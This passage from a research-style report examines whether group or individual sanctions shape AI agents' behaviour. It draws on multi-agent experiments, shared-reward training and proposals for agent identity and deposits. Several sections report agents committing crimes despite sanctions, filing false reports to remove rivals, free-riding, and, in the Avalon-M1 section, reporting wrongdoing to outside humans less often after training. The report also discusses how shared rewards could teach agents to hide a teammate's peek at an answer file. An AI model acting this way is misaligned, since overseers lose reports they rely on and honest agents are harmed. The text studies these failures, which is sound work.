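Large, reliable penalties improved cooperation even among people who could barely see what the others were doing. This supports the simple theory of deterrence, and the penalties worked without members having to police one another. Small penalties sometimes increased cooperation and sometimes reduced it, probably because their effect depended on how people interpreted the threat and how honest they thought the others were.

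The experiments offer much less support for peer policing. When members could both observe and influence one another, holding the group responsible did not measurably improve on individual sanctions. But none of these experiments clearly combined good information about the other members, a way to restrain them, and a group penalty heavy enough to make restraining them worthwhile. The forest patrols at Wolong came closest, but they had no comparison group.

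## Whether sanctions change how AI agents behave

A group sanction can make AI agents cooperate only if the agents respond to penalties and direct their own policing at rule-breakers. Experimenters who fine people can assume that their subjects want to keep their money. But legal scholar Noam Kolt points out in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that AI agents do not by default value money or freedom, which human punishments usually take away.

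### Three ways a penalty can act

If a provider suspends ten agents for a week because one of them copied the provider's database, the suspension could change their later behaviour in three ways. Developers could count it as a lower reward, and training could then adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A notice of the suspension could appear in an agent's context, the text the model works from, and lead the agent to change its plan. The suspension could also cost the operator money, and the operator might then rewrite the agent's instructions, remove some of its tools or switch to another model.

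Sanctions can fail to change an agent's behavior for several reasons. Developers may never train the agent on the incident. A notice of the sanction affects an agent only while it stays in the agent's context, and Johnson (2026) notes in *Deliberative Curation* that many agents keep no memory between interactions, so an agent may not know that it was sanctioned in the previous round. Johnson therefore proposes that the software running a shared knowledge base enforce sanctions by limiting what an agent can do there, but the paper's simulation did not test these limits. Such a limit can stop an agent from repeating a breach, but it deters only if the agent or its operator knows and cares about it. An operator may not notice the penalty, or may relaunch the agent under a new name.

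The experiments described here tested training and context. None included an operator that lost money and then changed its agent. Because operators value money, penalties that make them lose it may be the most dependable way to influence agents in commercial use.

### Penalties during training

Penalties can strongly shape an agent's behaviour when they are part of the reward it learns from. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, and an algorithm makes the ones that earned more reward more likely. The agents in the next two studies were small neural networks that learned a single game from scratch, not language models.

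*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) trained five agents on a public goods game with the same figures as Chen and colleagues' example, in which an agent gains 0.4 by not contributing. Each of the other four agents could fine a free rider. In theory, any fine above 0.1 should be enough, because four such fines exceed 0.4. The agents learned to cooperate fully once the fine reached 0.3, but with a fine of 0.2 they did so only if the punisher lost 0.4 or less by punishing.

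The fines also had to target the right actions. Each agent had a separate network trained to identify which of another agent's actions would hurt it most. When Tang and colleagues replaced this network with an untrained one, the agents' total reward fell from about 120 to 32 in a snow-clearing game, and from about 25 to almost nothing in a coin-collecting game. The rival methods let agents punish each other but had no such network, and with most of them the agents kept playing selfishly in at least some of the games. With one of these methods, both agents in the coin game learned to punish every action, and neither learned to collect coins.

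In Tang and colleagues' study, a formula set how often and how hard agents punished, so no agent could leave the punishing to others. In *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2025), agents learned for themselves whether to punish, and whom. Five agents played repeated prisoner's dilemmas over 2,000 episodes. An agent lost 10 points when it punished and its target lost 3, but an agent that punished a defector got back either 7 or 12 points. Punishment by the victim promoted cooperation when the punisher got back more points than it lost, and worked better still when agents could choose their partners by reputation. Cooperation was highest when uninvolved agents could punish too, but the agents earned more in total when only victims could.

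Both studies used individual sanctions. Such agents would probably learn much less from a group fine, because one agent's choice would seldom determine whether the group was fined. Suppose Tang and colleagues' five agents each lost 1 whenever at least one of them did not contribute. If each contributed half the time early in training, an agent would lose 0.4 by contributing and avoid only 0.06 in fines on average, so training would push all five towards free riding. Training would push them towards contributing only if each already contributed about 80% of the time, or if the fine were larger than 6.4. Developers could avoid this problem by training the agents to contribute before adding the group fine.

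### The agent that ignored 54 sanctions

The weights of a language-model agent usually stay fixed while it works, so a penalty can affect its behavior only through its context. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) tested sanctions in a simulated town of ten agents, all running a non-reasoning version of Grok 4.20. The agents could work, talk, vote and commit four crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson. Victims and witnesses could report a crime from anywhere. In some runs, reports led to sanctions at the same rate as Australian police act on similar crimes, which was 30% for punching. In others, a signed record of every action proved every true report.

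Across ten runs of two simulated days each, an agent named Anchor committed 233 of the 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour, or one turn. Anchor's profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its written reasoning Anchor treated being reported as more conflict rather than as a drawback.

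However, a purely selfish agent might have carried on too. Hyland-Wood and colleagues roughly estimate that an intimidation earned 80 points of influence and a sanction took away 210, but the other agents reported only about a third of crimes. The expected penalty was therefore about 69 points with certain proof and 34 with witness proof. Intimidation would have been unprofitable only if the agents had reported at least 38% of cases with certain proof, or 78% with witness proof. The study shows that a penalty that was too small on average failed to stop an agent instructed to cause trouble, not that AI agents ignore penalties in general.

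The other nine agents may well have responded. They committed 28 crimes when proof depended on witnesses and 11 when proof was certain. In earlier runs, where agents had to walk to a police station to report a crime, the nine committed 39 crimes without enforcement, 18 with witness proof and 9 with certain proof. They rarely received sanctions themselves, so if anything deterred them, it was probably the description of the rules in their prompts. The experiment cannot separate the effect of certain proof from the effect of telling agents about it. The number of crimes also varied widely between runs with identical rules, in one case from 2 to 123.

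A group sanction would have been disastrous in this town unless the other agents had found a way to restrain Anchor. If each of the 57 proven reports had led to a sanction on all ten agents, those innocent of the reported crime would have received up to 513 sanctions. They had some reason not to report crimes, since offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them.

Another of the studies tested how agents respond to undeserved sanctions, which any group sanction would impose. Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the ten agents among three organisations and had the platform's host cheat. The host let its own agents commit crimes, upheld none of the 42 complaints about them, and sanctioned innocent agents of the other two organisations 55 times. The victims tried to attack the host's agents 5 times, compared with 6 when the host was honest. They kept filing complaints, but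 none of them proposed removing any of the host's agents, although they could have. This resembles the passivity that Heckathorn describes. Agents like these might neither rebel against an unfair group sanction nor do much to prevent another.

Anchor belonged to the cheating organisation, and its colleagues filed 15 of the 42 complaints. Sharing an operator evidently did not keep them silent. But Anchor attacked them more often than it attacked outsiders, and they risked no group sanction if the host believed them.

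Blocking the crimes worked better than punishing them. When the town's software blocked the four actions, no crimes occurred in any run. A provider that can block a breach this way hardly needs a group sanction. Hyland-Wood and colleagues designed the software they were testing, but they registered their plans in advance and published every run.

### Agents that punish contributors

Letting agents punish each other helps only if they punish free riders. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* reports experiments in which four copies of a model from the 2024 Qwen 2.5 family played a public goods game for ten rounds. Each agent had 20 tokens a round, and in some groups an agent could spend 1 token to take 3 away from another. In comparable experiments with people, this option raised final contributions from about 3 tokens to 15, but among the AI agents it lowered them at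 every model size.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Who received more punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | Little difference |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | High contributors |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | Little difference |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | High contributors |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | High contributors |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | Low contributors |

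People who punish contributors are often taking revenge on those who punished them, but these agents were not, since receiving punishment in one round hardly affected how much they punished in the next. The pattern changed with the model's size and the wording of the instructions, so it may not hold for other models. But if a group fine led agents like these to punish one another more, it could backfire.

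Agents may also avoid a group that punishes free riders. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In every round, each agent chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without sanctions. Several of the models tested were reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The human figures in the table come from the earlier experiment that this one copied, and the human figure for joining the group with sanctions covers only the final rounds.

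| Players | Average contribution out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Contributed 5 or less | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% | Close to 0% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 |

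One o1-mini agent explained that, without sanctions, the best strategy for personal gain was "to free-ride". It was right about the game, and an agent that reasons this way might well respond to a penalty it could not escape. In this experiment, it could avoid the penalty by choosing the group without sanctions. Such agents or their operators might likewise respond to a group sanction by moving to a rival provider.

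o3-mini at medium effort always joined the group with sanctions and always contributed more than 5 tokens, so reasoning did not always lead to free riding. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran these games in early 2025, and all the models are now several generations old.

Every model tested gave more rewards than punishments. This may have been sensible, because a reward moved 1 token from one agent to another, whereas a punishment took 1 token from the punisher and 3 from the target. But Chen and colleagues assume in their model that agents will react to a group fine by punishing free riders, and agents that prefer to reward contributors might not.

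### False reports as a weapon

Competing agents can use a reporting system against honest rivals. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated marketing on social media, competition between chatbots, and a shared fishery. Half the agents followed the rules. The rest were bad agents, made by either instructing a model to win at all costs or training it on unrelated harmful material, such as bad medical advice and insecure code. The main experiments used Qwen3-Next-80B, a model from 2025.

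In the simplest system, any report permanently removed the accused agent. The agents trained on harmful material filed many false reports in the marketing and chatbot settings, although nobody had trained or told them to. The system removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, abused reporting in the same two settings.

In the fishery, most reports by the same agents were accurate. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that the agents reported accurately out of self-interest, since overfishing hurt everyone who shared the lake, while a chatbot gained from the removal of any competitor, honest or not. A group sanction could likewise make one member's breach harm the whole group, and so encourage members to police each other honestly. But it would also raise the reward for lying about outsiders. If one false report could suspend a rival's entire group, a dishonest agent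 could use it to remove ten competitors.

Ye and Steinhardt then tried sturdier systems. In the first of these, a very small language model checked each report before anyone was removed. A harsher version, called Backfire, also removed any agent whose report failed the check. The other two systems gave each agent a reliability score based on its past reports, and checked an accusation only when the scores of the agents making it added up to enough. In the simpler of the two, an agent with v confirmed and f rejected reports has a score of

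(2 + v) / (3 + v + f).

An agent that files three true reports and three false ones scores 0.56, not much below the 0.67 every agent starts with, so it could keep mixing lies with honest reports. The stricter version, EscRepVote, counts each false report more heavily than the one before. If the first counts as 3, the second as 6 and the third as 9, the same agent's score falls to 0.21. It would then take four such agents to trigger a check that one newcomer could trigger alone.

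The table shows how well each system removed bad agents while sparing good ones. Removing agents at random would score 1, and higher is better. The first three score columns are for bad agents trained on harmful material.

| System | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishery | Chatbots, with bad agents told to abuse reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every accused agent | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
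| Check each report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.36 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 6.83 |
| Reliability scores | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.62 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.83 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent that Ye and Steinhardt tested. Backfire did best against agents that lied constantly, but it also removed honest agents for occasional mistakes. A provider that does not know what kind of agents it will face would do better with EscRepVote.

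These scores measure who was removed, not whether the threat of removal made anyone behave better. Removing an offending agent prevents further breaches by it even if it cares about nothing, as long as it cannot come back. A group sanction also removes innocent members, which prevents breaches only if the threat had some effect on them beforehand.

### Taking back the gain

A penalty can also work by undoing the breach. *Restitution Over Deterrence* (2026) reports experiments in which language-model agents shared a fishery with one greedy outsider. Without formal enforcement, the fish ran out within two or three rounds despite social pressure. When a majority vote could immediately return the outsider's catch to the lake, results improved by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four families of models. Ejecting the outsider or returning the catch later worked less well.

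An example suggests why. Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and the fish left after each month's fishing double by the next month, up to a limit of 100 tonnes. The outsider takes 80 tonnes. If the others put the catch back at once, the lake is full the next month. If they eject the outsider but it keeps the catch, the remaining 20 tonnes grow to only 40. A fine on all the fishers would not return any fish to the lake either.

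Restitution is useful against an agent like Anchor because it does not require the outsider to care about penalties. It requires a majority willing to vote for it and a gain that can be returned, such as fish or computing time. Returning a copied database would not make it secret again. Two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5, partly restrained the outsider through conversation alone, so newer models may sometimes rely less on formal enforcement.

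### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compared a group sanction with an individual one. They show that some agents respond to penalties and that many police one another badly, but they don't show whether punishing the whole group would make that policing better or worse.

Researchers could test this directly by giving groups of ten agents a task in which breaking a rule is advantageous, and randomly assigning each group to one of four conditions: no rule, a rule without a penalty, an individual sanction, or a group sanction. The condition with a rule but no penalty matters because Xiao and colleagues found that stating a standard reduced lying among people more than a weak group penalty did. Language models follow instructions, so announcing a rule could affect them even more.

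The two sanctions should deter a deliberate breach equally well. If each agent breaks the rule by accident 2% of the time, an agent that expects the others to comply has about as much reason to comply under a group fine of 60 credits as under an individual fine of 50. Both sanctions should clearly exceed the gain from a breach, unlike those Anchor received.

The experimenters could then vary whether agents can see each other's actions, and whether they can block a breach or only report it. This would fill the gap that the experiments with people left. Some groups should contain an agent instructed to break the rule, and others only agents that might be tempted to. The experimenters would need to record breaches, true and false reports, attempts to hide a breach, the losses of agents that did nothing wrong, and how much useful work each group completed.

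Each group would count as one observation. If breaches varied as much between groups as crimes did in the most variable condition of Hyland-Wood and colleagues' study, the experimenters would need roughly 60 groups per condition to reliably detect a halving of breaches. That study had five runs per condition.

Researchers could test separately whether a penalty works through an agent's memory, its training, or its human operator. In one experiment, the agents' weights would stay fixed and only some agents would remember earlier sanctions. In another, the penalties would feed into training. In a third, human operators would pay the fines from their own earnings and could rewrite their agents' instructions between rounds. The third experiment would most closely resemble a group sanction in a real marketplace.

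## One shared reward for a team of agents in training

In the training experiments described so far, each agent had its own reward. But developers who train teams of language-model agents often score only the joint result. If one agent ruins that result, every member's reward falls, even if the others did their work properly.

### From a team score to an update

How strongly reinforcement learning encourages an action depends on the advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline, usually the average reward for the same task. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make everything the agent wrote in that attempt more likely if the advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

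With a shared advantage, the algorithm calculates one number for the whole team and multiplies every agent's update by it. *Dr. MAS* (2026) gives a common formula for teams of language-model agents:

A = (R − μ) / σ

Here R is the team's reward for one attempt, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards over several attempts at the same task. Suppose a team attempts a task 16 times and succeeds 6 times, earning 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Every agent then gets an advantage of +1.29 for each successful attempt and −0.77 for each failed one, whether or not that agent caused the failure.

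### Nine agents that each err one time in ten

Suppose nine agents each do one part of a task, and each errs 10% of the time, independently of the others. The team succeeds only if nobody errs, which happens about 39% of the time (0.9⁹), and fails the other 61%. Even when a given agent does its part correctly, the team fails 57% of the time because at least one of the other eight errs. Training therefore discourages that agent's good work more often than it encourages it.

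On average, training still favors good work over errors, because success is 43% likely after good work and impossible after an error. With the average reward of 0.39 as the baseline, and leaving out the division by σ, the advantage averages about +0.04 after good work and −0.39 after an error. The agent has a negative advantage in most attempts where it worked properly, but the positive advantage in the successful ones is larger.

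This signal weakens as the team grows. The last column of the table shows how many attempts training needs to estimate one agent's update with the same relative precision, assuming a single adjustable number controls how often the agent errs.

| Team size | Team succeeds | Team succeeds if this agent does its part | Attempts needed, compared with an agent judged alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 100% | the same |
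| 9 | 39% | 43% | 1.2 times as many |
| 20 | 12% | 14% | 2 times as many |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.6% | 28 times as many |

In this example, nine agents can share a score at little cost, while fifty cannot. The cost rises sooner when the agents' contributions add up to a total instead of all being essential. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, describe the variance of one agent's update in a team of N as approximately

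σ²(self) + (N − 1)σ²(others),

where the second term is noise from the other agents' choices. If each agent adds the same amount of noise, an update in a team of nine has nine times the variance it would have for an agent working alone, although it is still right on average. Bagnell and Ng (2005), in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, proved that in the worst case, algorithms that use only a team-wide reward need a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of agents. With rewards for local results, some algorithms need only a number that grows with the logarithm of team size.

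Learning can also stall completely. If each of the nine agents erred half the time, the team would succeed only once in 512 attempts. In about 97% of batches of 16 attempts, all 16 would fail, so every score would equal the average and the agents would learn nothing. An all-or-nothing group fine creates a similar trap. Partial credit, such as a score for the share of software tests passed, avoids much of the problem.

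### Crediting each agent separately

An early method of credit assignment, or working out what each agent contributed, was the difference reward, which *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces to work by Wolpert and Tumer in 2001. It compares the team's actual reward with the reward it would have received without the agent's contribution. In practice, researchers usually replace the agent's action with some default action. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) gives the formula, which in slightly simpler notation is

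Dᵢ = R(a) − R(a₋ᵢ, cᵢ),

where a is what all the agents did, a₋ᵢ is what everyone except agent i did, and cᵢ is the default action for agent i.

If the default action in the nine-agent task is to do one's part properly, an agent that alone makes an error gets a difference reward of 0 − 1 = −1. The other eight get 0, because they already took the default action. If two or more agents err, all nine get 0, because correcting any one mistake would not have saved the team. Difference rewards therefore never penalise an innocent agent here, but in 37% of failures they penalise nobody. On average, an agent still does better by working properly.

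To calculate a difference reward, developers need a simulator or a good estimate of what would have happened, and they have to choose the default action. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoided both requirements with a method called COMA. It trains a second network, the critic, to predict the team's future reward Q from the situation s and all the agents' actions. The advantage of agent i is then

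Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′) Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, a′)),

where πᵢ(a′) is the probability that agent i would have chosen the action a′, and the sum covers every action it could have taken. The formula compares what the agent did with the average of what it might have done, while holding the other agents' actions fixed.

With a perfectly accurate critic, an agent whose eight teammates all did their parts would get 1 − 0.9 = +0.1 for good work and 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 for an error, the same as an agent judged alone. If any teammate erred, the agent would get 0 whether or not it did its own part. COMA did better on average than the other actor-critic methods that Foerster and colleagues tested in battles from the video game StarCraft. But Yang and Liu point out that noise from other agents still grows with team size under methods of this kind.

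In teams that communicate only in text, developers can also credit individual agents by rerunning the work from any point in the log. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, replaced one message at a time, let the rest of the team finish the task, and compared the results. With four reruns per message, their ranking of alternative messages had a correlation of 0.69 with a ranking based on 16 reruns, compared with 0.29 for a critic. A two-agent team trained this way scored 8.28 points higher on a mathematics test than a team trained with the better of two rival methods. The calculation is reliable only if the log records everything that affects the outcome. Good logs therefore make it easier to assign individual credit in training and individual sanctions afterwards.

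Some developers use a model to judge what each agent contributed. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) describes a research team in which a judge credits each subagent for what its report added, or gives it a neutral zero when that is unclear. This is the opposite of punishing a whole group because nobody can identify the culprit.

### When individual rewards stop agents from helping

Individual rewards can make a team worse if its members need one another's help. In *s3* (2026), Jha, Faria and colleagues trained teams of four small language-model agents, each holding one private number. A team succeeded if at least one agent collected all four numbers and listed them in order. Teams succeeded 93% of the time when all four agents shared one reward, but only 13% of the time when each agent earned a reward only if its own list was correct. Many of the individually rewarded agents learned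 to read their teammates' numbers without sending their own.

Jha and colleagues compare this to a public goods game, and argue that a shared reward removes the dilemma. In the ten-agent game, an agent that contributes its 10 credits loses 7 but raises the group's total by 20. If training rewarded every agent with the group's total, each would gain 20 by contributing, regardless of what the others did, so universal free riding would no longer be stable. In a second task, where the agents searched a maze and any of them could find the exit alone, individual rewards worked about as well as a shared one.

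Agents can still become idle under a shared reward. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a pair of agents, one that planned and one that did the detailed reasoning. Training gave every turn the same advantage. The reasoning agent often ended up copying or summarising the plan, or writing nothing, and the pair's score on a mathematics test fell from 75.0 to 74.4. Instructions not to give trivial replies raised it to 75.6.

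Zhang and colleagues traced much of this to a detail of the training formula that favoured attempts with fewer turns. Correcting the formula reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. So an idle agent is not necessarily a free rider in the usual sense, because training can make it idle even when it gains nothing by saving effort.

### Nine agents and no individual credit

*Avalon-M1*, published in November 2026 by the company General Reasoning, tested a shared advantage on larger teams. One agent acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists. All the agents use the same model weights, share files and a message board, and work against a deadline. For each task, the algorithm compares 16 attempts and applies a single advantage to everything the agents wrote in each attempt, without estimating what each agent contributed. The developers of another system, Kimi K2.5, had avoided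 the problem of dividing credit among agents by training only the agent that coordinates the others.

The shared advantage gave the teams a strong enough signal to improve. Over 200 training steps, their average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. With eight hires allowed, the trained model scored higher than it did as a single agent on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and its average across all 16 was 3.6 points higher. Its score for writing advanced mathematical proofs rose from 23.8% to 39.0%, but its score on a test of command-line work fell from 48.3% to 41.6%.

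Much of the team's gain came from using more computation. A single agent that had to write as much text as the whole team achieved about four-fifths of the gain on the benchmarks where the team did better, though it took about three times as long. General Reasoning did not train a comparable model with individual credit, so the results show that a team can learn from a shared advantage, but not that this works better than individual credit.

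The agents became more helpful to their teammates. The share of attempts in which a specialist planned or offered to help another rose from 10% to about 60%, and the share that included a review of a colleague's work rose from 40% to 67%. Both changes make sense when every agent gains from its teammates' success.

This helpfulness did not carry over reliably to games outside training. In a public goods game without punishment, the agents contributed 81% of their credits at step 100, only 31% at step 150, and about half by the end. When the game included a punishment stage, they contributed 94–97% throughout. By contrast, the Qwen agents' contributions in the earlier experiments fell when they could punish one another.

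Cooperation also declined in the stag hunt. The agents increasingly mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff, but they did not talk more about self-interest. In a game between two teams, the share of credits that agents spent against their rivals fell from 56% to 10–12%, but they never put more than 1% into a pool that would have benefited both teams.

### Fewer reports to humans

*Avalon-M1* also tested how the agents behaved when they faced serious wrongdoing. In one scenario they could take control from the humans overseeing them. In another they were under pressure to approve a falsified safety report, and in a third to join a cyberattack. The table shows how often they reported the problem to humans outside the team.

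| Scenario | Reporting at step 50 | Lowest level | Reporting at step 200 | Did agents commit the harmful act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control from humans | All runs | 7% of runs or fewer | 7% of runs or fewer | Never |
| Falsified safety report | 68% of agents | 36–38% | 53% | At least 99% refused |
| Cyberattack | 77% of runs | 0% | 0% | Never |

In the scenario with the falsified report, reporting recovered to 68% at step 190 before falling again, and the net change between steps 50 and 200 was not statistically significant. The other two declines lasted. For most of training, an agent still considered alerting humans in nearly all runs of the cyberattack scenario, but by step 200 this had fallen to 70% of runs. For the most part, the agents still recognised the problem and refused to take part, but stopped telling anyone outside the team.

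A shared reward could cause this for much the same reason that a group penalty encourages members to hide a breach. If a report might lower the team's score, every member has something to lose. The deadline could have a similar effect, because writing to an outsider leaves an agent less time for the task. *Avalon-M1* proposes a simpler explanation, that training never rewarded agents for reporting to outsiders. Its experiments do not isolate the cause.

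Several details fit poorly with a cover-up. The agents had refused to take part, so they had no breach of their own to hide. Reporting of the falsified document also recovered, which a steadily growing habit of protecting the team would not explain. *Avalon-M1* cites earlier research in which agents working alone, with no teammates to protect, reported wrongdoing less often when their tasks were more complex or when they had alternatives to reporting.

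All of the results come from one training run. Each scenario was repeated 30 times at each stage, and the earliest measurement in the table comes after 50 steps of training. Researchers could test whether the shared reward matters by training the same model on the same tasks and deadlines but with individual credit, then comparing how often the two versions report. They could also train a third version with a reward for accurate reports. General Reasoning plans to experiment with rewarding reports.

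### Is a shared reward a punishment?

Some developers describe their training rewards in terms of punishment. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Everyone Contributes!*, include a "collective penalty" in their reward. Each agent loses reward for the computing it uses, earns a bonus for the quality of its own work, and receives a share of the team's final score. If that score falls below a threshold, every agent also loses a fixed amount. The penalty, like a group fine, is meant to discourage free riding. Liang and colleagues prove that if the bonuses and the penalty are large enough, every agent contributes in the only equilibrium. A group fine alone would leave it stable for every agent to free ride.

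An ordinary shared score is harder to call a punishment, because it can be low even when no agent did anything wrong. If a team fails because the task was too difficult, its members get the same negative advantage as if one of them had been careless. Even a good attempt gets a negative advantage if the other attempts were better. The algorithm also treats a penalty the same as a missed bonus, since adding 100 points to every score would leave all the advantages unchanged.

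A shared score also affects innocent agents differently from a group fine. In the nine-agent example, an agent that does its part properly has an average advantage of +0.04, so training encourages its good work in the long run. A group fine takes something from innocent members every time, with nothing to make up for it. Training also changes the weights directly, even if the agents know nothing about the score, and the instances that did the work have usually finished before the change takes effect.

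These differences matter less when developers tie the shared score to a rule. Suppose they deduct 1 point from the team's score whenever they learn that a member has looked at a hidden answer file. This is about as close to collective punishment as a training signal can be, because the developers respond to one agent's breach by lowering the reward of all nine.

It could also teach the agents to keep quiet about a teammate's breach. Suppose one member looks at the file in all 16 attempts, a teammate reports it in four of them, and the developers would not otherwise have found out. If the attempts go equally well otherwise, the 12 without a report get an advantage of +0.58 and the four with a report get −1.73. Training then makes reporting less likely, even though no agent reasoned about what it had to lose. To prevent this, the developers could waive the team's deduction when a member reports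 the breach, give the reporter a separate reward, and penalise only the agent that looked at the file.

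## Proposals to hold groups of AI agents jointly answerable

An AI agent may be able to escape a penalty by returning as a copy under a new name. If a provider bans an agent for copying its database, the operator can start another instance from the same files and register it with a new key. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) compares this to setting up a "phoenix company" to escape an old firm's liabilities. People find it harder to start afresh because they cannot easily change their fingerprints or their acquaintances.

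A developer could also replace a sanctioned agent with a slightly different one. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) imagine a developer replacing a sanctioned "Model A" with a "Model A.1" whose parameters differ by 1%. Nobody has settled how much an agent has to change before it counts as a new one.

### What a threat to one agent is worth

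Suppose an agent has paid a deposit D, which it forfeits if the provider catches it breaking a rule. It can then wait out its ban, or abandon its name and pay I for a new identity. If the new identity is cheaper, the length of the ban makes no difference, and the threat deters a breach only if

q(D + I) > g,

where q is the chance of being caught and g is the gain from the breach. If copying the database is worth 30 credits, the provider catches 30% of copiers and a new identity costs 2 credits, the deposit has to exceed 98 credits.

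Anything valuable that an agent would lose with its old name also counts towards I. If its reputation is worth 60 credits, a deposit of just over 38 credits is enough. If the provider caught 90% of copiers, even an agent with no reputation to lose would need a deposit of only about 31 credits. The deposit works only if the agent or its operator cares about losing credits.

Leibo and colleagues find a precedent for such deposits in Roman law. A slave owner could set aside a fund, the *peculium*, for a slave to do business with, and the owner's liability was limited to the value of the fund. They suggest that AI agents could have a "digital peculium" in the form of an escrow account or insurance. The cap makes the risk manageable for the owner, but the threat of losing the account does little to deter an agent that can gain much more than the account holds.

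### One breach under two designs

Leibo and colleagues sketch two ways to make sanctions harder to escape. In both, registrars would issue credentials, and the companies that run the underlying language models would refuse to serve agents without valid ones.

In the individualist design, each agent has a lasting identity, which registrars tie to the agent's human operator if it has one. The agent may also have to put up a deposit. Software looks for penalized agents that have disguised themselves.

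In the relational design, which draws loosely on Confucian ethics, an agent can operate only as part of a recorded network. A registrar checks who created the agent, which organisation it belongs to and who has agreed to supervise it, and may also ask whether its peers accept it.

Suppose the copier and the other nine agents belong to one organisation, and another AI agent supervises them. The table shows what could happen to each party after the copying.

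| Party | Individualist design | Relational design |
|---|---|---|
| The copier | Loses its registration and deposit, and goes on a register of offenders | Receives the heaviest sanction |
| The supervising agent | No sanction | A weaker sanction, such as reduced capacity or closer monitoring |
| The other nine agents | Carry on as before | Joint probation if they failed to monitor one another |
| Later agents from the same creator | May start on probation, if the operator may create any | Closer scrutiny |
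| The operator or organisation | Liable, if anyone can identify it | Damage to its reputation |
| Agents that deal with the copier afterwards | Risk sanctions themselves | May damage their own standing |

Much of the relational column is not strictly collective punishment. If the supervisor ignored an obvious warning, it is sanctioned for its own failure, as North Osney may have been when it was fined. The same is true of the nine agents if each neglected a duty to monitor the others. But if only two neglected that duty and all nine go on probation, the other seven are punished collectively.

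Later agents cannot be at fault for a breach that happened before they existed. Scrutinising them more closely is containment rather than punishment, as long as it ends once the provider has good evidence that they are safe.

The relational design could make a new identity much more expensive, because another organisation would have to take the newcomer in and risk being punished for it. Suppose that organisation would lose 40 credits if the newcomer broke a rule. Its expected loss is 0.4 credits for an agent with a 1% chance of breaking a rule, and 20 credits for a returning offender with a 50% chance. If it passes this loss on to the offender, a new identity costs the offender 22 credits instead of 2, and the deposit needed to deter copying falls from 98 credits to 78.

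This works only if the organisation can recognise returning offenders. If they make up a tenth of newcomers and can't be told apart from the rest, the average risk is 5.9%, and every newcomer pays about 2.4 credits. Offenders then get in for little more than before, while honest newcomers pay nearly six times what they should. A dishonest operator could also create several organisations and have them vouch for one another's agents, so somebody still has to check that the organisations are real and have something to lose.

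Like other group sanctions, the relational design must exempt those that report breaches promptly, or supervisors and peers will have a reason to hide them. Idowu and colleagues propose a similar rule for agents that collude, under which the first to hand over its logs gets immunity and later ones get progressively less protection.

Leibo and colleagues offer these designs as possibilities and have not tested them. Their best evidence for graded consequences is Elinor Ostrom's research on shared resources such as irrigation systems. She found that institutions were more likely to manage these resources well if their sanctions ranged from mild to harsh. But she studied human communities, whose members could not copy themselves as AI agents can.

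### Ethereum's correlation penalty

Ethereum, a public blockchain, already imposes an automatic penalty that grows with the number of offenders. A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers maintain. On Ethereum, accounts called validators deposit the currency ether and vote on which blocks of transactions to add. If a validator signs contradictory messages, the software takes part of its deposit and expels it, a penalty called slashing.

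A slashed validator pays a small fixed penalty at once. Ethereum's *beacon chain* specification now sets this at 1/4,096 of its balance. Eighteen days later comes the correlation penalty, for which eth2book.info's *Slashing* gives the formula

min(B, 3SB/T).

B is the validator's own balance, T is the total balance of all active validators, and S is the total balance of the validators slashed in the 18 days before and after its own slashing. For a validator with 32 ether, the formula gives these amounts:

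| Share of all deposits belonging to slashed validators | Correlation penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01 ether |
| 1% | 0.96 ether |
| 10% | 9.6 ether |
| One third or more | 32 ether |

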